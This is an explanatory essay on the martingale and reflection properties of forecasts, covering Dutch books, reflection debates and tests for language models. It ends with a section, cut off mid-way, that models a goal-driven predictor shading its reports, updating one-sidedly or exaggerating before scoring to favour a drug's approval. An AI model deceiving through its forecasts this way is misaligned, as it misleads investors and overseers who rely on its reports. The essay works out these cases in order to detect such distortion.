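# Martingale and reflection tests of a predictor's expected future beliefs

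## What it means for a forecast to equal its own expected future value

A predictor is any person, model or market that assigns probabilities to claims and revises them. Its beliefs have the martingale property when its current probability for a claim equals the average probability it expects to give after seeing more evidence. By this standard, an investor who is sure of thinking better of a company next month has a reason to think better of it now. The property follows from elementary probability theory, and its names in different fields include conservation of expected evidence and the principle of redundant reflection.

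People often seem to violate this property. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst gives the example of politics, where ideological sorting makes beliefs change in predictable ways. The property matters in AI because people who want a system that only predicts, such as the one in Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal, need signs that it is not using its forecasts to pursue goals. If a system chose its reports or its evidence to bring a later probability to a preferred value, this might be detectable in how its probabilities changed over time, even if each day's answers looked sensible.

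### Credence, supposition and updating

A credence is the probability a predictor assigns to a claim at a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the rules that credences should obey at any one moment: none is negative, the credences in a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in a claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Credences that obey these rules have static coherence. Credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation break the second rule because they add up to 1.05. A predictor with those credences would accept a price of $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. If it bought both, it would pay $105 and collect $100 whatever happened. Philosophers call a set of bets like this, each acceptable by the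 predictor's own credences but together guaranteeing it a loss, a Dutch book.

A conditional credence is a credence on a supposition. For a claim A and evidence E,

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}.$$

Moving from supposing E to learning E requires a further rule, conditionalization. A predictor that learns E and nothing else should set its new credence in A to its old credence in A given E. In effect, it drops every possibility that E rules out and scales up its credences in the rest proportionally until they sum to 1. The handbook entry *Conditionalization* distinguishes this rule from the formula for conditional credence. The formula, from which Bayes' theorem follows, relates credences held at one time, while conditionalization is a norm about credences at two different times.

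### A drug awaiting approval

Suppose a predictor gives a drug a 0.4 chance of approval while one large trial has still to report, and gives a good trial result probability 0.25. Its credences over the four ways things could turn out are these:

| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good trial | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Bad trial | 0.225 | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

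The credence in approval given a good trial (G) is 0.175/0.25, or 0.7. Given a bad one (B) it is 0.225/0.75, or 0.3. Since approval must come with either a good trial or a bad one, the two entries in the "Approved" column add up to the credence in approval, and the law of total probability follows:

$$P(A) = P(A \mid G)\,P(G) + P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = 0.7 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.4.$$

Naimi, Nabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Law of Iterated Expectation Primer for Causal Inference*, explain the same law as a weighted average, in which the group averages, weighted by each group's share of the population, add up to the overall average. They add that the identity holds for any probability distribution, which would include mistaken ones.

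Nothing so far concerns the future. Now assume that the predictor will conditionalize on the trial result. Its credence after the trial, $p_1$, will then be 0.7 with probability 0.25 and 0.3 with probability 0.75, so the sum above is also the expected value of $p_1$. Writing $p_0$ for today's credence and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ for the possible results,

$$E[p_1] = \sum_i P(A \mid e_i)\,P(e_i) = P(A) = p_0.$$

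A forecast has the martingale property when its current value $p_0$ equals the expectation of its later value $p_1$, so that its drift, $E[p_1] - p_0$, is zero. Van Fraassen's reflection principle is closely related. Under this principle, supposing that one's later credence in a claim will be r, one's current credence in it should be r.

A rational predictor can know which way its forecast will probably move, but the net change it expects is zero. In the drug example, the predictor knows that a fall is three times as probable as a rise, but the fall would be 0.1 and the rise 0.3, so the two cancel in expectation. Vladimir_Nesov, Ruby and colleagues, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, describe the same balance, in which a low probability of strong evidence one way goes with a high probability of weak evidence the other way. The common gloss that a rational predictor cannot foresee the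 direction of its next change of mind is therefore wrong if taken literally.

The property also does not limit how far a credence may move. The regulator's decision will take the credence in approval to 1 or to 0, so the predictor can be certain of a change of at least 0.4 and still expect zero drift. The size of a change depends on how much evidence is already behind the credence, which the credence itself does not show. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), a study of belief in language models, gives the example of one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty. If the predictor began with every bias of the coin equally probable, its credence that the next toss will be a head is 0.5 after either record. One more head raises that credence to 0.6 after the short record and to only about 0.51 after the long one. A tail would lower it by the same amount in each case, so the expected drift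 is zero in both.

### One observation after another

Let $H_t$ stand for everything the predictor has observed up to time t. The property then applies afresh at each step, and by repeated averaging it reaches any later date as well:

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid H_t] = p_t, \qquad E[p_{t+k} \mid H_t] = p_t.$$

Suppose the drug's trial was good, the credence is now 0.7, and a safety review comes next. If the review has a 0.8 chance of coming out clean, and a clean review would raise the credence to 0.8, then a review that finds problems has to lower it to 0.3, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. The reason, given in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), is that an agent should have already made, in the previous round, any part of the next update that it could predict from what it already knows. The paper applies the property to AI agents that choose one experiment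 after another.

A forecast should equal its expected future value even after a long run of evidence in one direction. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*. An analyst gives equal credence to two hypotheses, that a process succeeds exactly half the time and that its success rate is unknown, with every rate equally probable. Five successes in a row raise the credence in the second hypothesis from 0.5 to 16/19, or about 0.84. A sixth success now has probability 0.80 and would raise the credence by about 0.06, while a failure has probability 0.20 and would lower it by about 0.24. These possible changes cancel out on average, so the expected credence is still exactly 16/19, whether the analyst looks one observation ahead or 100 billion.

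Mathematicians call a fair game a martingale. Metodiev and colleagues quote the probabilist Joseph Doob as saying that "the game man plays with nature as he learns more and more is fair."

### Four things to ask a predictor for

A test of the property needs numbers from the predictor, and there are four that an experimenter can collect:

- the current credence, here 0.4;
- the conditional credences, asked for in advance (0.7 if the trial is good, 0.3 if it is bad), together with the probability of each result;
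- the self-forecast, meaning what the predictor expects itself to report once the trial is over;
- the later report, meaning what it does say when the result is in.

Which of these a test compares decides what it can find.

| Comparison | What a mismatch would mean |
|---|---|
| Current credence with the average of the conditional credences | Today's answers do not fit together |
| Current credence with the average of the self-forecast | The predictor expects its own reports to drift |
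| Conditional credence with the later report | The predictor did not update as it had indicated, or it learned something else as well |
| Self-forecast with the later report | The predictor misjudged its own behaviour |
| Current credence with the later report, over many questions | Credences have in fact moved in a predictable direction |

Conditional credences and self-forecasts are easy to confuse because they coincide for a predictor that is certain it will conditionalize. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, distinguish them when asking whether a person's beliefs could have come from Bayesian updating on some model of the evidence, possibly a wrong one. The self-forecast must average to the current credence. The condition on the later reports alone is much weaker, requiring only that the current credence lie strictly between the lowest and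 the highest of them. If the current credence is 0.4, reports of 0.9 after a good trial and 0.1 after a bad one would meet this condition, but reports of 0.7 and 0.45 would not, since no weighted average of the two equals 0.4.

People can update their beliefs well and still predict badly how those beliefs will change. Bohren and Hauser cite an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022) in which participants drew unbiased conclusions from their own past behaviour but underestimated how much they would learn.

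Researchers have begun to collect these numbers from language models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model for the probabilities its "future self" will give after reasoning through an ethical dilemma. The answers to such prompts deserve some suspicion, because in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that saw the exact evaluation questions still predicted their own behaviour with an average correlation of only 0.24. Given the same record of their past behaviour, another model predicted their behaviour better than they did. To study later reports, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, showed models evidence released after their training cutoff and compared the resulting shifts with those of human forecasters. The models often moved in the right direction, but much too little.

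### Coherent every day, incoherent across days

Static coherence governs credences held on the same date. Suppose that on Monday a predictor gives approval 0.4 and refusal 0.6, and its credence in approval conditional on a bad trial result is 0.3. On Tuesday it sees a bad trial result but gives approval 0.9 and refusal 0.1. Each day's pair sums to 1, and no axiom has failed, even though Tuesday's credence in approval differs from Monday's conditional credence.

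A predictor can also be coherent on a given day even if its self-forecast differs from its current forecast. On Monday it might give a drug a 0.4 probability of approval and expect to report 0.6 on average after the trial. The probability axioms allow this because the first credence is about the drug and the second is about the predictor's own behaviour. The axioms do constrain how the current credence relates to the conditional credences, so a predictor that fails that comparison is incoherent on Monday. A predictor whose answers are coherent every day can violate the martingale property only in its self-forecasts or its later reports.

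Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, proved that coherence places few constraints on how forecasts change between dates. For any series of outcomes and any series of coherent forecasts that never give a possible outcome zero probability, there is a probability model under which the whole history could have occurred and each forecast was the right conditional probability given what the forecaster knew at the time. The forecaster may have learned more than an observer can list. A weather service, for example, knows whether it rained yesterday and also has readings from stations around the globe. Similarly, the jump to 0.9 after a bad trial might reflect a leaked memo from the regulator.

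Vovk therefore turns to a stronger requirement, agreement with reality, and tests it with an imaginary bettor. The bettor starts with one unit of money, buys bets at today's forecast prices, sells them at tomorrow's, and may never go into debt. If the bettor grows rich, the forecasts were bad. For example, if a forecaster's credences regularly rose from 0.4 to 0.5, the bettor would buy at 40 cents and sell at 50. A single such trade proves nothing, and the evidence against the forecaster grows only as the gains accumulate.

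### Whose probabilities do the averaging

The probabilities in an expected value can come from the predictor or from observed frequencies. An own-expectation test averages the later credences, weighting each by the predictor's own probability for the evidence that would lead to it. A realised-update test averages the changes in credence that actually occurred over many questions, so each size of change is weighted by how often it occurred.

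A perfectly coherent predictor can pass the own-expectation test and fail the realised-update test. Suppose the drug predictor faces a large batch of similar drugs, gives each the same numbers, and is right about what a good or bad trial implies but wrong about how often trials succeed: half of them come out well, where it expected a quarter. By its own probabilities the later credence still averages 0.4. In the data it averages 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, a realised drift of 0.1. (If the results came in one at a time, a Bayesian would notice and revise the 0.25, so the failure is clearest when the predictor answers all the questions at once.)

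*Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi, 2021) gives a more extreme case, a Bayesian whose credence always rises. It starts at 0.5, and the evidence then moves it to 0.8 a quarter of the time and to 1 otherwise. This is possible because the Bayesian gave probability 0.4375 to a third signal, which would have sent the credence to zero but never arrives. The Bayesian therefore expected its future credence to average 0.5, while the actual average is 0.95.

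In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) concludes that people can fail a realised-update test either because they don't update by Bayes' rule or because they have wrong beliefs about what evidence to expect. An observer who doesn't independently know those beliefs can almost never rule out the second reason, so Molavi doubts that Bayesian updating is testable in many environments. Laboratory experiments are an exception, because the experimenter controls the evidence and can tell the subjects how it arises. Asking people for their probabilities over the evidence also helps, because the tester no longer has to guess them.

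Realised drift is closely related to calibration, which means that claims given probability p come true a fraction p of the time. If a predictor's later credences are calibrated, their average over all the claims it first gave 0.4 equals the fraction of those claims that come true. The average change is therefore that fraction minus 0.4. In the batch of drugs, half win approval, so the drift of 0.1 is exactly the error in the original forecast. A predictor can be calibrated without learning, though. If 40 per cent of drugs win approval, a predictor that gives every drug 0.4 and ignores every trial is perfectly calibrated and never drifts.

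An overall average can also hide movements that cancel. A predictor that went from 0.7 to 0.8 on one question and from 0.3 to 0.2 on another would show no average change, even though both forecasts moved away from 0.5. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for this pattern in language models by regressing the change in credence on the starting credence. The slope, which is the score, is 0.5 for these two questions and should be zero under the martingale property. The paper interprets a positive slope as belief entrenchment, a tendency to update towards what one already thinks, and cites Molavi for the claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality. But Molavi's equivalence holds under the predictor's own probabilities, whereas the regression uses updates that actually happened. A positive slope could therefore come from entrenchment or from a model that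 updates correctly given mistaken expectations about the evidence.

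## When a rational predictor may expect to change its mind

The martingale property held in the drug example because the predictor was certain it would conditionalize on the trial result. A predictor without that certainty may expect its credence to rise or fall on average, and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether this expectation makes the predictor irrational.

### Treating one's later self as an expert

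Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in 1984. If $p_0$ stands for the predictor's credences now and $p_1$ for its credences at some later date, the principle is

$$p_0(A \mid p_1(A) = r) = r$$

for every value r that the predictor thinks it might come to hold. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes a predictor that obeys this rule as treating its later self as an expert. If it learned only that it would give a claim 0.8 next week, it would move to 0.8 now.

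Reflection implies the martingale property. By the law of total probability, the current credence is the average of the current credences conditional on each possible later credence r, weighted by the probability of r. Under reflection, each conditional credence equals its r, so this average is the expected later credence.

A predictor can have zero expected drift and still violate reflection. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, imagines a drug that makes people certain how a coin toss will come out, and is as likely to make them certain of heads as of tails. Someone about to take it gives heads a probability of 0.5 and expects to give it 0.5 on average afterwards, so the expected drift is zero. But if they suppose that the drug will make them certain of heads, they should still give heads 0.5, which violates reflection. A test that only averaged the self-forecasts would miss this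 violation.

### Van Fraassen's bets

Van Fraassen defended reflection using a Dutch book with bets placed on two dates. Suppose that on Monday a predictor gives a drug a 0.4 chance of approval and will hear a presentation by the manufacturer before Friday. It thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the presentation will persuade it and raise its credence to 0.8, although it now thinks such a presentation would justify only 0.6. Otherwise its credence will fall to 0.2, which it thinks would be justified. Monday's credences are coherent, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. But the expected credence on Friday is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, a drift of 0.1 from Monday's 0.4.

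A bookie who knows all this can offer three bets, which follow the general recipe in Briggs's paper:

1. On Monday the predictor sells the bookie, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if the drug wins approval. They cancel the sale unless Friday's credence turns out to be 0.8. The price is fair, because the predictor's credence in approval on that supposition is 0.6.
2. Also on Monday, the predictor bets $10 at even odds that Friday's credence will be 0.8. It gives this a 0.5 chance, so the bet is fair too.
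3. On Friday, if its credence is 0.8, the predictor buys for $80 a ticket that pays $100 on approval. By Friday's credence this is a fair price.

| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.8, drug approved | −$40 | +$10 | +$20 | −$10 |
| Credence 0.8, drug refused | +$60 | +$10 | −$80 | −$10 |
| Credence 0.2 | $0 | −$10 | no bet | −$10 |

The predictor sells for $60 what it will later buy back for $80, and the second bet spreads that $20 loss so that the predictor also loses if its credence falls. In general, if the predictor gives probability d to reaching credence r, and its current credence supposing it will reach r is n, the bookie makes d(r − n) for each dollar the ticket pays. (If n is larger than r, the bookie takes the other side of every bet.) Here the bookie makes 10 cents per dollar, which equals the drift because the predictor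 distrusts only one of its two possible later credences.

Van Fraassen's argument has the same form as David Lewis's Dutch book for conditionalization, which Paul Teller published in 1973. The third bet in Lewis's version depends on what the predictor learns, whereas in van Fraassen's it depends on the credence the predictor reaches. Anyone who accepts Lewis's argument but rejects van Fraassen's has to find a relevant difference between them.

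### Drink, drugs, dinner and the sirens

Many philosophers want to reject van Fraassen's reflection principle. Maher's main example is a person who knows that after ten drinks they will feel sure they can drive safely. If they are certain they will have ten drinks tonight, reflection requires them to be sure now, while sober, that they will be able to drive safely afterwards. Briggs retells an example from David Christensen in which a drug called LSQ makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take it should expect their credence that they can fly to rise by almost 0.99, but should not raise it in advance.

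Forgetting can have the same effect without any drug. In William Talbott's example, a diner eating spaghetti knows that they will eventually forget this meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Their credence that they ate spaghetti tonight will then fall from nearly 1 to 0.1, but this gives them no reason to doubt it now. Frank Arntzenius showed that a predictor can face the problem even if its memory works perfectly. In his example, a fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If they go by sea, the monks escorting them will replace their memories of the sea with false ones of the mountains. The traveller in fact goes through the mountains, but on arrival they can no longer rule out that their memories are false. Their credence that they came through the mountains therefore drops from 1 to 0.5.

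Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples were like the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows what he will want, and he does not let that future opinion guide him now. Van Fraassen's answer no longer relied on Dutch books. He argued that a person who violates reflection cannot regard their own way of changing opinions as rational, and Ulysses presumably does not regard his as rational.

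The diner may expect to change their mind because they expect to lose information, but a predictor who expects to gain information has no such excuse. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who believes a groundbreaking hypothesis, knowing that most scientists in that position come, with good reason, to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs argues that if the scientist expects the later doubts to rest on true evidence, properly weighed, they should lower their credence today, without waiting for the contrary evidence.

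### Reflection with conditions attached

Briggs turns this difference into a principle called Qualified Reflection. A predictor should obey reflection if it is certain both that its later credence will equal its current credence conditional on whatever evidence arrives, and that it will not become certain of any false evidence. Given some idealising assumptions, including that the predictor knows its own current credences, reflection then follows from the probability axioms. The ten drinks and spaghetti examples violate the first condition. LSQ could violate the first by corrupting the predictor's reasoning, or the second by making it hallucinate evidence.

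Hardly any real predictor can be certain of both, so Briggs adds a version for those that come close, Distorted Reflection:

$$p_0(A \mid p_1(A) = r) = r - D_r.$$

Here $D_r$ is the amount by which the predictor expects r to exceed the credence that its evidence would support. In the example with the manufacturer's presentation, $D_{0.8}$ is 0.2 and $D_{0.2}$ is zero. Averaging the equation over all the possible values of r gives

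$$E[p_1] - p_0 = E[D_r],$$

so the drift a predictor expects is exactly the net overconfidence it expects of itself.

Expected errors can cancel in this average. Briggs uses Maher's example of Persi, a magician so eloquent that he can make you certain of whatever he says about a coin toss. You are 90 per cent sure that Persi knows how the coin landed. If he makes you certain of heads, the credence you ought to have is 0.95 (he knows, or he is guessing and has a one in two chance of being right), so $D_1$ is 0.05. If he is equally persuasive about tails, the error is equal and opposite, and the expected drift is zero. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's "Rational Joe" is a milder case. Joe knows he may misjudge his evidence but doesn't know in which direction, so his expected later credence still equals his current one. A predictor can therefore pass a test of average drift because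 it doesn't know in which direction it will err.

### Self-doubt or incoherence?

None of this explains what is wrong with van Fraassen's bets. Maher argues that a sensible bettor would refuse them. A predictor that foresees Friday's purchase can work out on Monday that it will lose $10 in every case, so it declines the first bet. This is right as advice about gambling, but a predictor that planned to violate conditionalization could avoid Lewis's bets in the same way, so the reply cannot show why Lewis's argument should succeed and van Fraassen's fail. Maher defends conditionalization on other grounds, by distinguishing between foreseeing a change in credences and making it. It can be rational to expect one's credences to shift in a way that violates reflection, but under suitable conditions it is irrational to cause such a shift.

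Briggs instead separates two defects that a Dutch book can expose. A predictor is incoherent if its credences conflict, and self-doubting if it suspects that they do or will. To tell which defect a Dutch book exposes, Briggs takes the bets the predictor actually makes and asks whether they would lose in every possible situation, including those where its credences were different. Suppose Friday's credence is 0.2, and the predictor has made only Monday's two bets and lost $10. If its credence had been 0.8 and the drug had been refused, those two bets would have won $70. The loss was therefore not inevitable, so by this test the predictor is only self-doubting. In Lewis's case, the bookie's third bet depends on the evidence. Briggs assumes that the predictor cannot be mistaken about its evidence, so situations with different evidence do not count. The bets lose in all the others, so the test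 classifies violating conditionalization as incoherence.

Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, found a problem with this test. Suppose the predictor will know on Friday what its credence is. That knowledge is then part of its evidence, so situations in which it has a different credence no longer count, and van Fraassen's bets lose in every situation that still counts. Briggs's test now classifies the predictor as incoherent. But a diner who might forget the spaghetti does not become incoherent by being able to tell, later, how confident they are. In correspondence that Mahtani quotes, Briggs accepted the verdict and replied that a predictor that might fail to conditionalize, for all it knows, falls short of coherence even if it ends up conditionalizing by luck. Mahtani thinks this standard is too strict. Someone who works quickly through a chess position and gets the right answer,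 without being quite certain of having reasoned correctly, has not been incoherent. If Briggs's test fails, either both Dutch books show incoherence or neither does.

Mahtani later proposed another way to distinguish between Dutch books. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, a predictor counts as incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch books for the probability axioms pass this test and the one for reflection fails it, but whether the one for conditionalization passes remains open. Rescorla (2022), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, accepts the conclusion about reflection but rejects the reasoning, on the grounds that people bet on claims whose meaning is settled, so what would happen under another meaning is irrelevant.

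Rescorla's own objection is that van Fraassen's bookie has to know the predictor's credence on Friday. If the credence is 0.8 and the bookie wrongly thinks it is 0.2, the third bet never happens, and if the regulator then refuses the drug, the predictor ends up with $70. People do misjudge each other's credences, and their own as well. For example, a defence lawyer may be confident that a client is guilty but believe that they are not confident of it. If the bookie can make mistakes, a coherent predictor that conditionalizes but violates reflection no longer faces a sure loss, whereas a predictor that follows some rule other than conditionalization still does. Briggs was looking for this difference between the two arguments, although Rescorla leaves open whether Lewis's argument ultimately succeeds.

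Van Fraassen answered in 2023 that it would be very odd for people not to know their own credences. As Zollman and Dorst report his point in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (2024), such a person could call a claim 40 per cent likely and add that they had no idea how likely they thought it was. They reply that this sounds odd only if the speaker knows that the number accurately expresses their credence. Someone who is guessing at their own opinion can say it naturally.

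Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, seems to offer the best way to save the principle without denying the counterexamples. On Huttegger's account, a Dutch book shows that the predictor's current view conflicts with its expected later view, but does not imply that the predictor should resolve the conflict by changing its current view. Ulysses' credences fail the test, which correctly indicates that he expects to think badly. It may even be sensible to accept a defect such as forgetting, since remembering everything would be a burden. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, gives a separate rule for forgetting, a backward-looking counterpart to van Fraassen's principle.

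Huttegger also gives an argument for reflection that doesn't involve a bookie. Suppose the predictor scores a credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose also that on Monday it gives the drug a 0.6 chance of approval, conditional on its Friday credence being 0.8. Under that condition, a credence of 0.8 has an expected error of 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28, while a credence of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.24. The predictor therefore expects that its later self could do better with the information it will have by changing 0.8 to 0.6. A predictor that expects to use its information as well as possible doesn't expect any such correction to help, so it satisfies reflection.

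### Evidence that is hard to read

So far, every predictor that expects drift has expected something to go wrong. Some philosophers think drift can be reasonable even when nothing goes wrong, because people cannot always tell what their evidence is. Someone looking for a flaw in a long proof will know if they find one, but if they find nothing, they may not be able to tell how thorough the search was or how much less suspicious they should be. Bernhard Salow and Kevin Dorst are among those who have studied updating on this kind of evidence. Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* alludes in its title to the worry that people could then seek out evidence they expect to improve their opinion of themselves.

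Zollman and Dorst illustrate the idea with a coin toss. A predictor assigns heads a probability of 0.5. It will become certain of heads if the coin lands heads and stay at 0.5 if the coin lands tails. Its expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a drift of 0.25 from its current credence.

The obvious objection is that a predictor still at 0.5 should conclude that the coin landed tails, because a head would have made it certain. But it can draw this conclusion only if it knows that it is still at 0.5. Zollman and Dorst therefore distinguish two predictors with the same drift. One always knows its own credence but is unstable, meaning that after a tail it starts to take seriously a possibility it had ruled out, that the coin landed heads and it failed to notice. The other keeps all its earlier assumptions but is non-introspective, meaning that it does not know its own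 credence. They tested each against three kinds of bookie.

| How the betting works | Unstable predictor | Non-introspective predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor posts prices and the bookie reacts to them | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless it learns its credence from its own prices |
| The bookie proposes bets and reacts to the answers | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless it learns its credence from its own answers |
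| The bookie fixes every offer in advance | Sure loss | No sure loss |

If the non-introspective predictor learns from its own behaviour, it escapes the first two bookies, but its drift disappears as soon as it posts a revealing price or refuses a revealing bet. Lasting drift therefore requires noise between what a predictor believes and what it does. Zollman and Dorst cite a cognitive science model in which people form a judgement by drawing a few samples from their underlying beliefs. A predictor with a credence of 0.6 that drew five samples would report 0.6 only about 35 per cent of the time, and would often report 0.4 or 0.8, so nobody could infer its credence from a single answer.

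Forcing a predictor's credences to satisfy reflection could make matters worse if it really cannot tell a tail from no news. It could satisfy reflection by ignoring heads as well and always staying at 0.5, but its expected squared error would then be 0.25, compared with 0.125 if it learns about heads and drifts. Zollman and Dorst show that it would also rather leave any decision to its drifting later self than to one that ignored the coin. Moving to 0.75 now would not remove the expected drift either. If it would stay at 0.75 after a tail, its expected later credence becomes 0.9375, and repeating the adjustment would satisfy reflection only once it was certain that a coin nobody has tossed will land heads.

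### Doubting the source

A predictor can understand its evidence perfectly well and still doubt whoever supplied it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model a person who hears a signal and is told how often the source sends that signal in each possible state of the world. The person gives this description a weight τ, the degree of trust, and gives the remaining weight to some other account of where the signal comes from. They then apply Bayes' rule to the mixture:

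$$p(\omega \mid s) \propto \left[\tau\,\sigma(s \mid \omega) + (1-\tau)\,\rho(s \mid \omega)\right] p(\omega),$$

where σ is the stated probability of signal s in state ω, and ρ is its probability on the other account.

In the drug trial from the previous section, the predictor starts at 0.4 and, if it trusted the report, would move to 0.7 after a good result or 0.3 after a bad one. Suppose it instead thinks the manufacturer is equally likely to report honestly or to announce a good result whatever happens. An announced success then raises its credence only to 0.46, while an announced failure still lowers it to 0.3, because a dishonest manufacturer would never announce one. The predictor expects a good announcement with probability 0.625, so its expected later credence is 0.625 × 0.46 + 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.4, and it passes the own-expectation test. If the manufacturer is in fact honest, good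 announcements come only a quarter of the time and the average later credence is 0.34.

An experimenter who knew the source was honest would record a drift of −0.06 and might mistake the predictor's suspicion for pessimism. Such suspicion seems to be common. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95 per cent of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the description of the evidence they had received.

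### Changing one's mind by thinking

A predictor can also change its mind without new evidence. A predictor that has not calculated the trillionth digit of π might assign probability 0.1 to its being a 7. After a long calculation, it will assign 0 or 1. The usual derivation of the martingale property does not cover this case, because it assumes that the predictor obeys the standard probability axioms, which require credence 1 in every logical truth. Since the digit follows from the definition of π, such a predictor would have assigned 0 or 1 from the start.

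Huttegger's argument from accuracy avoids part of the problem. It applies to what Brian Skyrms calls black-box learning, where the predictor cannot list the evidence it might receive but can list the credences it might end up with. One of Huttegger's examples is thinking something over. But the argument still assumes that the predictor's current credences are coherent.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, drop that assumption. They model a reasoner with limited computing power as a market that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical claim, and revises its prices each day while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. They prove that for any efficiently generated sequence of claims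 $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$,

$$P_n(\varphi_n) - E_n\left[P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty,$$

where $P_n$ is the price on day n, f(n) is a later day, and $E_n$ is the market's own expectation on day n. They call this "no expected net update". If the market kept pricing claims at 0.4 while expecting to price them at 0.6 later on, a trader could profit from the gap again and again, much as van Fraassen's bookie does. A companion theorem on self-trust comes close to the reflection principle itself: supposing that its later price for a claim will be above some level, the market's current credence in the claim is, in the limit, at least about that level.

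Both results hold only in the limit. They allow drift on any day and give no date by which it must become small, and the algorithm in the paper is much too slow to use. Still, they suggest that having more thinking to do does not generally justify expecting one's probability to rise or fall. A predictor that assigns a probability of 0.4 and expects to assign 0.6 after more thought already has a reason to assign more than 0.4. We can make the same comparison between a language model's answers before and after it reasons.

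### Before calling a violation a fault

A tester who finds that a predictor expects to drift can then ask for its current credence supposing it later reports r. The predictor awaiting the manufacturer's presentation would answer 0.6 for a later report of 0.8, and 0.2 for a later report of 0.2. These answers average to its current credence of 0.4, so its Monday credences are consistent and the drift reflects distrust of its later self. If it answered 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the average would be 0.5, and its Monday answers would contradict each other, which self-doubt could not explain.

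Even if the answers fit together, the distrust might be unjustified. The arguments above suggest what a tester should establish before treating the drift as a fault:

- The predictor has reason to expect that it will remember what it knows now and weigh new evidence as it would today. A model that expects retraining, or expects to lose part of its context, may reasonably doubt this.
- It expects the evidence to be true and believes the tester's account of where the evidence comes from.
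- It will be able to tell what it has learned, including when it has learned nothing.
- Its reports follow its credences closely enough that noise cannot account for the gap. Asking the same question many times gives some idea of how large the noise is.
- It has had time to use the information it already has.
- It will not bring about the change itself. Ulysses can reasonably distrust the opinions that the sirens will give him, but by Maher's distinction he would have no such defence if he chose to have his mind changed.

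## Goal-driven distortions that make belief changes predictable

Suppose a predictor remembers what it knew, understands the trial and trusts whoever reports the result, so none of the causes of drift discussed so far apply. But it would rather have people believe the drug will win approval, perhaps because its training rewarded forecasts that pleased the manufacturer. It could act on this preference by shading its reports, choosing which evidence to gather or influencing the regulator. Choosing evidence or influencing the regulator can leave the expected belief unchanged, so both need separate treatment. Shaded reports are easier to analyze, because simple arithmetic shows whether they break the martingale property.

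In the drug example, an honest predictor assigns approval a probability of 0.4 today. It assigns a probability of 0.25 to a good trial result, which would raise its approval forecast to 0.7, while a bad result would lower it to 0.3. The calculations below are derived from these numbers, not measured on a real system. They concern the predictor's reports, because a predictor that shades its reports may privately believe something else.

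### Three ways to favour approval

The crudest method is to set a floor, where the predictor reports honestly today but will never report less than 0.6 after the trial. A good result still takes the report to 0.7, but a bad one now takes it to 0.6. The expected later report is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.625, a drift of 0.225 from today's 0.4. The forecast rises even if the trial fails.

One-sided updating is harder to notice. The predictor responds fully to good news but only half as much as it should to bad news, so a bad trial lowers its report from 0.4 to 0.35 instead of 0.3. Its expected later report is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.4375, a drift of 0.0375. A floor of 0.35 would produce the same two reports, so a tester would need worse news to distinguish the floor from half-updating. If a disastrous trial justified a credence of 0.1, the floor would keep the report at 0.35, while half-updating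 would lower it to 0.25.

The predictor could also exaggerate now and correct itself before anyone scores the forecast. It reports 0.6 today, while investors are deciding whether to buy shares in the manufacturer, and then reports an honest 0.7 or 0.3 after the trial. The expected later report is 0.4, so the drift is −0.2. Human forecasters sometimes have a reason to exaggerate too. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that under the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, a forecaster with correct beliefs can sometimes expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than they believe.

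### Each day's answers can still fit together

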